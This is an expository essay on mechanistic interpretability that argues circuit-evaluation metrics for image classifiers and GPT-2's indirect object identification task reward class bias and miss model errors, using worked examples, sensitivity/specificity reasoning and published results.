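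### Better evidence or a bias towards the class

A circuit may score higher than its model on pictures of class c because it leaves out channels that respond to misleading cues, which gives the evidence for c more weight. It can also score higher if it leaves out the channels that support other classes, because it then predicts c even when there is little evidence for it.

In an invented example, a classifier has two channels just before its output. The "teeth" channel adds to the crocodile score, and the "spout" channel adds to the teapot score. The crocodile circuit keeps the teeth channel and sets the rival spout channel to zero.

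| Picture | Teeth | Spout | Full model | Crocodile circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crocodile | 3 | 0 | crocodile | crocodile |
| Crocodile with a curved tail | 1 | 2 | teapot | crocodile |
| Teapot | 0.5 | 3 | teapot | crocodile |

Accuracy on the two crocodile pictures rises from 50% to 100%, but the circuit is no better at recognising crocodiles and now labels the teapot a crocodile too. The toy model lost a suppressor, whereas this circuit lost the competition from other classes, but a score on crocodile pictures hides both losses.

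Anani and colleagues favour the explanation that certification removes misleading cues. They looked at the pictures that most strongly activate individual channels. For the class "digital watch", the channels in the certified circuit respond to watch faces and dials. The channels the method abstained on mostly respond to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches but don't identify them. The certified watch circuit is 34% smaller than the baseline and scores 26% higher.

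The known weaknesses of image classifiers make this explanation plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. A network classified different photographs of the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. Removing the channels that respond to such backgrounds could help classification.

A language experiment in *Certified Circuits* also supports the claim that removing parts of a network can improve it on unfamiliar inputs. On a version of indirect object identification with distracting clauses, GPT-2 small gets 79% of the prompts right, the baseline circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. A circuit can't gain on this task by always giving the same answer. The certified circuit's gain of 12 percentage points over the full model is far smaller than the 87-point gain on ImageNet-A.

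In the paper's leading example, the certified circuit for the African crocodile keeps a channel that responds to teeth and drops one that responds to birds. Birds may be a misleading cue for crocodiles, but the bird channel probably also supports the network's many bird classes, so dropping it would make the circuit less able to answer "bird". Pictures of what activates a channel can't separate these two effects, but testing the circuit on a photograph of a bird with no crocodile in it could.

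The stability results have a similar limit. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds, the circuits for a class had an average overlap of 0.973, where 1 means identical. When they searched again on the shifted test sets, the certified circuits changed less than the baseline ones. Stability improved most on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A, where accuracy also rose most. One would expect these results if certification isolates a stable core of crocodile features, but also if it reliably selects the channels that push hardest towards "crocodile".

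One of the paper's controls is a majority vote, which keeps every channel selected in more than half of the runs. It scored above the baseline but well below the certified circuits, so averaging many runs doesn't fully explain their higher scores. The strict threshold also contributes something, but because the comparison uses cACC, we can't tell whether the threshold makes circuits more accurate or just more likely to predict their own class.

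The choice of channel score matters more. The certified circuits reach 0.94 on ImageNet-A when the search ranks channels by relevance, 0.36 when it ranks them by how strongly they activate, and 0.28 when it uses each channel's rank within individual pictures. All three versions carry the same guarantee, so stability alone doesn't produce the 0.94. Gradients estimate how a channel affects an output, so if that output is the score for class c, the relevance method would favour channels that push towards c. That would fit a class bias, but it would also fit the method simply being better at finding the important channels.

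The effect of circuit size is ambiguous too. Accuracy rises and then falls as the circuit grows. Anani and colleagues attribute the fall to "competing or spurious features" in larger circuits. Spurious features are misleading cues, but competing features may be evidence for other classes, and a classifier needs that evidence to reject pictures that don't show c.

The gains also depend on the network. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, certified and baseline circuits differ by only about two percentage points at their best. Ablation removes less in this network. Setting a channel to zero at one of the four points in ResNet-101 removes everything the channel carries, whereas in the transformer it removes only one layer's contribution and the rest of the signal continues past that layer. This may leave more of the evidence for other classes in place, though no experiment in the paper tests this.

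Separating the two explanations would require running each circuit on pictures of other classes and counting how often it predicts c. Anani and colleagues already had 4,950 such pictures for each circuit, since they used 100 classes with 50 pictures each. If certification removes misleading cues, this false-positive rate should be close to the full model's or lower. If certification creates a bias towards the class, the rate should be higher, probably most of all for similar-looking classes such as alligators. The paper and its appendices report neither this count nor scores for random circuits of the same size.

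A circuit needs a very low false-positive rate to match the full model. If the full model gets 22% of pictures wrong and has 1,000 equally common classes, its errors are spread across those classes, so the average class has a false-positive rate of 0.22/999, or about 0.02%. A circuit that wrongly accepted just 1% of pictures from other classes would produce about 45 times as many false positives.

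Recognising crocodiles includes rejecting things that aren't crocodiles, so the negative cases belong to a crocodile circuit's task. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that a circuit should keep its performance only on the specified task and may differ from the model elsewhere. This is reasonable for unrelated abilities, since a circuit for completing names doesn't need to translate French, but a crocodile circuit still needs to reject teapots.

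### False alarms counted as correct answers

One of the five test sets, ImageNet-O, does consist of negative cases. Hendrycks and colleagues started with a larger collection of photographs, removed every class in an ordinary ImageNet classifier's label set, and kept the remaining pictures that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a class in that set. They made the dataset to test whether networks can detect unfamiliar objects, so a network should have low confidence on each picture. Anani and colleagues likewise describe the objects as absent from the ImageNet label set.

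The full model has an "accuracy" of 0.81, even though a network can't name an object that isn't among its possible answers. The folder names explain what counts as a correct answer. One of the dataset's creators uploaded the files to the Center for AI Safety's *imagenet-o* page on Hugging Face, where each file name gives the true object and a confidence. A key on the same site translates the folder codes into class names.

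The folders are evidently named after the classes that the network wrongly predicted. The "jellyfish" folder contains pictures of an X chromosome, a smoke screen and the sun's photosphere. The photosphere also appears in the original paper, where ResNet-50 labels it a jellyfish with 99% confidence. The "candle" folder from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) contains pictures of grape juice, chalk and caramel, and the CAIS "croquet ball" folder contains a bowling ball, a cannonball and a chocolate egg.

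A score computed from these folder names counts a circuit as correct when it classifies grape juice as a candle. Only this reading of the labels explains how the full model could reach 0.81, so by the true label these scores are false-positive rates. The increase from 0.93 for the baseline circuits to 0.98 for the certified circuits, which the paper lists as an improvement, is then a drop in specificity on these pictures from 7% to 2%. The full model's specificity is 19%.

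Some of the pictures may have the wrong label. *In or Out?*, an audit of datasets of this kind, found that most of those in common use have severe problems, and that in some cases more than half of the pictures contain objects from known classes. However, a positive result from the candle circuit would be correct only if the picture contained a candle, not just an object from any known class. Hendrycks and colleagues also had graduate students memorise the classes and check the pictures over several months.

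The model makes the mistake on 81% of the pictures, so most of them are positive cases when its own answer is the reference standard. A circuit that reproduces these mistakes is faithful. But the certified circuits also make the mistake on at least 17 of the 19 pictures in every hundred where the model avoids it.

Two rows of the table can be combined into a rough two-sided test, with ImageNet pictures as positive cases and ImageNet-O pictures as negative ones. Certification raises sensitivity from the full model's 78% to 95%, and the false-positive rate from 81% to 98%. Both rise by 17 percentage points, so Youden's J stays at −0.03, as one would expect if the circuits were just more likely to output c whatever the picture. If they had become better at recognising their class, sensitivity should have risen more than the false-positive rate.

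This comparison is only suggestive. The negative cases are extreme: Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they fool a similar network, so a circuit that fails on them may still reject ordinary teapots. But pictures chosen to fool an intact network should, if anything, fool an altered one less often. The classes may also differ between the rows. Anani and colleagues say they used the same 100 classes on every test set except OOD-CV, but that can't be exactly right for both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which share only about 60 classes according to the lists Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues published in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*.

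### Removing the object from the picture

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, also score circuits on pictures of their own class, but they use a different ablation. Their search method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers and selects edges instead of channels. Edges outside the circuit take their values from a second version of each picture, in which software has cut out the object and filled in the background. Vi-CD removes an edge if doing so barely lowers the target class's score.

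As with the plain background in the toy model, a circuit needs to carry information about the animal to pass, not just a constant bias towards zebras, provided the network doesn't already classify the empty field as a zebra.

The background is the same in both versions, so any evidence it provides reaches the output whichever edges the circuit contains. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because the search doesn't need to include edges that carry only background information. But the circuit's score can still depend on that information. A zebra circuit might pass partly because evidence from the grassland, carried by edges outside the circuit, already favours "zebra".

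Vi-CD also avoids circuits that outscore their model, because Żukowska and colleagues use only pictures that the full model classifies correctly. The model's accuracy on these pictures is therefore 100%, and the two reference standards agree. But the pictures are all still positive cases. The paper describes the task as distinguishing pictures of class A "from those of competing classes", yet the main results report accuracy only on class A.

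By that measure, Vi-CD reaches nearly perfect accuracy on a standard vision transformer with fewer than 10% of the edges. The strongest competing method, EAP-IG, needs about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. Żukowska and colleagues also test randomly chosen edges, which perform much worse. This control shows that a small circuit doesn't score well merely because the rest of the network keeps running on the altered picture. It can't rule out a class bias, though, since a circuit that always answered "zebra" would also beat random edges.

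Another experiment measured both a wanted and an unwanted effect. The network had to match pictures with captions, and a benchmark inserted words for weapons into some captions to cause errors. Żukowska and colleagues took circuits for three kinds of gun and suppressed the corresponding signals along their edges. The network then chose a manipulated caption about 5% of the time, down from 11.7%, while its general ability to find the right caption stayed about the same or improved slightly. Suppressing the same number of random edges reduced the rate to about 9%, roughly two fifths of the effect. The gun circuits therefore carry more weapon-related information than random edges do, but they aren't essential to matching captions in general. This is evidence that the circuits are task-specific, but it doesn't show how often a rifle circuit would mistake an umbrella for a rifle.

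The paper comes closest to that question in an appendix on merged circuits. Żukowska and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes and found 20 circuits per class in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. For each pair of classes, they merged a circuit for one class with a circuit for the other and tested the result on pictures of both, so the test is two-sided. They report that the merged circuits can distinguish the two classes without further training. They also compare these circuits with random edges, but show the accuracies only in a graph.

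This result is evidence against a strong bias in the individual circuits. If the church circuit pushed every picture towards "church", the merged circuit would tend to mislabel pictures of golf balls. But the merged circuit also contains the edges that recognise golf balls, and these may outweigh a moderate bias, so the church circuit alone might still label a picture of a golf ball as "church". The paper reports no test of a single-class circuit on pictures of another class.

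The ten classes are also easy to tell apart. They include a fish, a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and come from a collection designed to be easy. Elsewhere, Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for two similar dog breeds, the Pembroke and Cardigan corgis. These circuits share many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. If they overlap this much, the ability to tell the breeds apart must depend on the relatively few edges that differ. The search for the Pembroke circuit may drop an edge whose only role is to rule out Cardigans, as with the inhibitor in the toy model. Running the Pembroke circuit on pictures of Cardigans would show whether this happens.

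## Indirect object identification: circuits that keep the right answers and lose the errors

A test on indirect object identification can be one-sided, even though a circuit that always gives the same answer can't score well. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the prompt more than 99% of the time. A circuit meant to explain the model should also account for its errors, but these are so rare that they hardly affect an overall score.

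### The task and the published circuit

Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. The repeated name, John in the earlier example, is the subject's, who does the giving. The other name, Mary, is the recipient's and should come next. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. A three-step procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

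Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven groups, three of which carry out these steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that the subject's name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name-mover heads away from the subject. The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A fourth group, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the name that the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes in training.

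Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the recipient's name above the subject's 99.3% of the time. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since it can also continue with words such as "the". The error rate depends on the scoring rule. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small continue the text and checked the first word it produced. By this rule, it failed on 61 of 300 prompts, or 20%. Of these failures, 42 were among the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The study is small, but the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% in five random samples of prompts. The error rates below all come from the narrower rule of comparing only the candidate answers, under which errors on this task are rare.

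### What the 87% depends on

The published faithfulness of 87% is the circuit's average margin for the right name divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues recalculated it with other reasonable methods. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every word position than at only the specified ones. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean and were higher when the subject's name came first.

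The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% of the margin on the first prompt and 200% on the second, so the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that the average of ratios gives substantially higher scores for this circuit.

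Averaging the ratios gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers one name. If the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

The ratio of averages has a different weakness, because the model's errors hardly affect it. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.7% of prompts, with an average margin of −0.5, and the circuit gets all of them right with a margin of +3. Correcting these errors adds about 0.02 to the circuit's average, against a full-model average of 3.56. The circuit's score therefore rises by less than one percentage point, when it should fall because the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors.

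### Large failures on single prompts

An average can also hide prompts on which the model is right and the circuit is badly wrong. To find the worst cases, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 task prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement values, and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. It measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, which is 0 when each possible next word has the same probability in both.

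For indirect object identification, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, so even the average match was poor in this test. In the worst pair, Sean gives a basketball to somebody and the model strongly predicts "Tiffany". The circuit's top prediction is "them", and "Tiffany" is not among its top three.

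Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The other four pairs involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the mismatch came from how the prompts were paired. In the original tests, the prompt that supplied the replacement values had the same place and object as the task prompt. Restoring that restriction improved the circuit's average match to the model, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. A circuit for the year-comparison task did much better, making the same first choice as the model even in its ten worst pairs.

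Single prompts may be a poor guide to mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit can agree with the model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding edges can also bring the circuit's overall function closer to the model's while worsening the match on that input. A mismatch on one prompt is therefore weaker evidence against a circuit than failure across a whole class of prompts, and circuits do fail to match the model on the class of prompts that the model itself gets wrong.

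### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, sorted prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly. In each group, they measured how often the circuit gives the model's answer. They call the two rates correct agreement and error agreement. When the model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong answer to agree, so a correct answer from the circuit lowers error agreement.

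GPT-2 small answered 884 of 100,000 new prompts wrongly. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of circuit on all of those prompts and on 10,000 of the others. One was the circuit that Wang and colleagues found manually. The other three came from automated searches: ACDC; EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each edge; and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. All three searches were set to match the model's full output distribution, so none of them specifically rewarded right answers. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical rule for comparison.

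| Circuit | Ablation | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Manual, 26 heads | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
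| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Rule that always solves the task | (none) | (none) | 100% | 0% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduce at least 97.3% of the model's right answers but at most 41.7% of its errors. F does not reflect this gap. Under resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuit has an almost perfect F of 1.002 but reproduces only 17.6% of the errors. When the manual circuit's F falls from 0.956 to 0.644, its error agreement rises.

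Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The manual circuit then reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but only 10% of its errors.

### A rule that always solves the task

In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a test set of 26,000 prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. A rule that always names the recipient would agree with the model on the other 25,775 prompts, or 99.1%, while reproducing none of the errors. The manual circuit reproduces 32 of the errors and 25,605 of the right answers, so it agrees with the model on 98.6% of all prompts. The rule therefore scores higher than the circuit on overall agreement. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published circuit agrees with the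 model on 99.00% of 100 test prompts, mistakes included, which is about what the rule would get.

The rule always solves the task correctly, so its answer changes with the prompt, whereas the crocodile circuit gives every photograph the same label. Balancing the names or their order in the test set therefore won't expose the rule's flaw, which appears only when the model's errors count as the positive cases. Error agreement is then the sensitivity and correct agreement is the specificity. The rule scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its Youden's J is 0, the same as for a medical test that is negative for everyone.

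The manual circuit behaves rather like an ideal solver when the model's errors become more common. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with an extra sentence that repeats the recipient's name, so that both names occur twice. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts. When the recipient's name appeared twice, the model's margin for the right name fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. When it appeared three times, the model's margin was 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17, giving a faithfulness of 2.59.

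Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation. The circuit uses its duplicate-token heads only at the subject's second occurrence, and mean ablation blocks their signals from every other word. The circuit therefore never detects that the recipient's name is repeated too. To run the circuit, the researcher has to mark the subject's position, which reveals which name is wrong. They didn't see this effect on the standard prompts, where only one name is repeated, so it doesn't explain the low agreement on errors there.

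### Tasks on which the model errs more often

Errors are much more common in the Docstring task, in which a small four-layer transformer completes the documentation of a Python function. The model must choose the next argument from 14 candidates, and it gets 35% of prompts wrong. A solver that always answered correctly would agree with the model on only 65% of prompts, so overall agreement is less misleading here.

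Under mean ablation, a manual circuit for this task reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers but only 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, but mainly because the circuit now reproduced only 47.2% of the right answers, so a smaller gap can mean a worse circuit. The EAP-IG circuit, under mean ablation, reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%). Small circuits can evidently reproduce errors, even when they have to pick the same wrong answer as the model out of 13.

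Zhang and colleagues also tested multiple-choice science questions from the MIB benchmark. Google's Gemma-2 2B language model got 38% of the harder questions wrong in the set used to search for circuits. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors. The search set contained many errors, so a shortage of them can't be the only reason that circuits reproduce errors less often than right answers.

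Giving errors more weight in the search produces a circuit that reproduces more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct answers. In another experiment on indirect object identification, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the set of 26,000 prompts, changes of this size would reproduce about 60 more errors and lose about 2,000 correct answers.

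### Restoring missing heads

A more targeted repair did much better. Zhang and colleagues started from the manual circuit, in which each of the 26 heads works at one kind of word position, such as the end of the prompt. They then searched 3,574 other head-position pairs for additions. The search rewarded error agreement, penalised losses in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point, and applied a small penalty for each addition. The repaired circuit has 63 additions, making its total number of parts more than three times the original.

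On the 26,000 held-out prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. That is 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers reproduced. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search's intended limit.

The repaired circuit agrees with the model on 98.7% of all prompts, still below the ideal solver's 99.1%. The model's low error rate also limits what one can conclude when the circuit names the wrong person. The repaired circuit does this on 445 prompts, and the model makes the same mistake on 169 of them, a positive predictive value of 38%. The original circuit's positive predictive value is 16%.

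Adding any 63 parts brings a circuit closer to the full model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested random additions with a matching structure. The resulting circuits had an error agreement of 17% to 41%, with a median of 29%. Size alone can therefore double the original error agreement, but it doesn't explain the rise to 75%.

They then looked for the cause of the 137 recovered errors. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. When they inserted only this changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. In another test, they replaced the restored heads' object information with the corresponding information for "snack" and left the prompt unchanged. The repaired circuit then named the right person on 107 of the 137 prompts.

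The three-step procedure doesn't use the object, but the object matters in these errors, in the failures on "the keys", and perhaps in the mismatches over kisses and necklaces. The three studies used different scoring rules and looked at different failures, which may not share a mechanism, but each study found an influence that the procedure leaves out.

### Shifting the output towards the subject's name

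Error agreement, like correct agreement, can be misleading on its own. With two names to choose from, the only possible error is to name the subject, so a circuit that always names the subject has 100% error agreement and 0% correct agreement.

A milder version, which is harder to notice, subtracts the same amount from the circuit's margin on every prompt. The circuit then picks the subject's name on the prompts where its margin was smallest. The model will get some of those prompts wrong, so error agreement rises even though the subtraction adds no information about any prompt.

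This can make a repair look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues took the replacement values from prompts on which the model errs, and error agreement went up. But a constant shift towards the subject's name reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many right answers. The new replacement values may therefore only have biased the circuit towards the subject.

They applied the same control to the 63 additions. Using separate validation prompts, they chose a constant shift for the original circuit to match the repaired circuit's correct agreement. On the test set, both circuits had 98.93% correct agreement, but the shifted circuit reproduced 20.4% of the errors and the repaired circuit reproduced 75.1%. This is like comparing two medical tests at the same specificity, so that neither can look better just by returning more positive results.

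Results under resample ablation, which the search hadn't used, support the same conclusion. The additions raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. A constant shift can't raise both rates when there are only two answers, because raising one lowers the other.

With more than two answers, a constant correction can improve both error agreement and correct agreement. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had evidently been biased towards certain letters. The correction removes this bias from the output but doesn't show which part of the model was missing from the circuit.

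### Close calls

Circuits might lose errors simply because the model tends to prefer the wrong name by only a small margin, so even a slight disturbance from the ablation can reverse its choice. If so, right answers with similarly small margins should be equally easy to reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error in indirect object identification with a right answer that had nearly the same margin, and found a match for 805 of the 884 errors.

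Differences in margin explain much or all of the gap for some tasks. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins matched those of the errors. For Gemma-2 on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes after margins were matched.

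For indirect object identification, the gap between right answers and errors remained for every circuit and every type of ablation. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but 14.8% of the errors. Fragility would affect both groups equally, so something must be biasing this circuit towards the right name.

The matched prompts also help to explain why resample ablation raises error agreement. On these close calls, it makes the circuits name the subject more often but hardly improves how well they identify the prompts on which the model does so. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement is 40.0%, but its correct agreement is only 71.3%, so Youden's J is 0.11, compared with 0.10 under mean ablation. For EAP-IG, J is 0.25 under resample ablation and 0.24 under mean ablation. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, it is 0.05 or less under both.

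### Circuits that claim to explain only success

Someone who proposes a circuit may reply that it was never meant to explain errors. Wang and colleagues define a faithful circuit as one that performs the task as well as the whole model. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, presents their circuit as explaining why the model has a low loss on this task, meaning that its predictions are good on average. The appendix also defends comparing average losses, on the grounds that if noise drives part of a model's behaviour, an explanation that had to match every output would also have to explain the noise.

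This position is reasonable, but it limits what a high score can support. If only success counts, an ideal solver scores perfectly however it works internally, so the score has to be combined with other evidence that the circuit resembles the model. Wang and colleagues provided such evidence by tracing what each group of heads attends to and what it passes on.

The argument from noise is weaker for this task. A single changed signal reproduced 120 of the 137 errors that the repair recovered, which suggests many of them share a cause. The repaired circuit still misses a quarter of the errors, some of which may be noise.

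Wang and colleagues also used their written account of the model's procedure to predict when the model would fail. They reasoned that a model that finds the subject by looking for a repeated name should struggle when both names are repeated, and it did. The isolated circuit doesn't reproduce this weakness, because running it requires the researcher to specify where the subject's name is repeated.

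## Benchmarks where the right circuit is known

The tests so far judge a circuit by its outputs. When researchers already know which connections, or edges, a model uses for a task, they can compare a proposed circuit's edges with the known ones. The cases to classify are then edges instead of pictures or prompts. An edge is positive if it belongs to the known circuit, and a search method classifies it as positive by including it in the proposed circuit. Sensitivity is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method includes, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes.

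### Hand-found circuits as the reference standard

Conmy and colleagues scored their ACDC search in this way in 2023. The size of an ACDC circuit depends on the threshold below which a change in the output counts as unimportant, so they ran the search at many thresholds and plotted each circuit's sensitivity against its false-positive rate to give a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 if the method perfectly separates the edges in the known circuit from the other edges, and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random.

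On indirect object identification, ACDC had an area of 0.87, compared with 0.82 and 0.79 for two older search methods. ACDC's area fell to 0.59 when it maximised the margin between the two names instead of matching the full output distribution.

The area is also a poor guide to any single circuit on the curve. For the year-comparison task, one circuit found by ACDC had 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Its precision, the share of included edges that are correct, was 100%. But the manual circuit has 262 edges, so the ACDC circuit's sensitivity, the share of correct edges that it included, was only 26%.

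Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Turning a published circuit into a list of edges also took some guesswork. For indirect object identification, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For year comparison, they left out many connections that would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit.

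The hand-found circuit for the Docstring task doesn't do the task. The average margin in favor of the right argument is 0.48 for the full model but −1.6 for the circuit. A 258-edge ACDC circuit has a margin of 0.58, much closer to the model's. Since the hand-found circuit has 37 edges, at least 221 of the ACDC circuit's edges count as false positives, although it presumably needs some of them to do the task.

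Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same kind of reference to test edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. Averaged over three tasks, EAP had a higher area under the ROC curve than ACDC, even though its estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of replacing each edge's value. They repeat the warning that "human-found circuits are imperfect" and add that this kind of test is impossible for tasks nobody understands yet.

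Finding most of the right components doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. In the first toy model, a circuit made of the bias and the detector has two of the three right components and no wrong ones, but it outputs yes for every picture. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that GPT-2 small circuits from EAP and from EAP-IG, their improved version of it, both contained most of the components in the reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on several tasks. They conclude that measuring overlap can't replace testing faithfulness.

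### The base rate of circuit edges

Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Suppose 300 of them belong to a circuit, a base rate of 0.9%. A search method with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% finds 270 of the 300. It also includes 2% of the other 32,191 edges, or 644, so only 30% of the 914 edges in its circuit are correct.

The ROC area doesn't show this, because it is still 0.94 if straight lines join this result to the two ends of the curve. The next table compares this method with another invented one that finds slightly fewer of the right edges but includes no wrong ones.

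| Method | True edges found | False edges included | Precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 270 of 300 | 644 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Second | 264 of 300 | 0 | 100% | 0.94 |

The areas are equal because the first method's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both two percentage points higher, and these differences cancel out. But they amount to only 6 more correct edges and 644 more incorrect ones. To reach 50% precision at the same sensitivity, the first method would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Every circuit with at least that precision lies in the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, where large differences in precision hardly change the area.

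A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, so it separates the two methods clearly. *Criterion M4*, from the same set as *Criterion I2*, calls for researchers to report the areas under both curves and to prefer the precision-recall area for small circuits. It also calls for the score of a random ranking, which equals the base rate, or 0.18 for the 26 heads out of 144 in the indirect object identification circuit.

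Beating the random score is a weak requirement when the base rate is low. *Criterion M4* sets the pass mark at a ROC area of 0.85 and a precision-recall area above the random score. In the example, the random score is 0.009, so the first method passes easily with a circuit that is 70% wrong. The precision-recall area itself is therefore more informative than whether it beats the random score.

Precision also isn't comparable between tasks, because it depends on what share of the model's edges belong to the circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small. At the first method's error rates, precision would be about 60% on indirect object identification, where their reference circuit has 1,041 edges, but 27% on year comparison, where it has 262.

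### CPR and CMD

For most tasks, no one knows which edges belong in the circuit, so MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mainly uses the normalised faithfulness score F. Each search method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Edges outside the circuit take their values from an altered prompt, usually one with a different answer. Plotting F against the share of edges kept, k, gives a faithfulness curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways.

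- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ F(k) dk. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk. The best value is 0.

They disagree when circuits outperform the model. The table gives three invented curves, joined by straight lines between the sizes shown.

| Curve | F at 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
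|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises above 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Matches the model from 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Recovers nothing up to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The curve that rises above 1 has the best CPR of the three, but its CMD is almost as bad as that of the curve that recovers nothing until half the edges are included. The circuits on the rising curve have margins up to twice the model's, and CPR rewards this, as the accuracy score for image circuits did.

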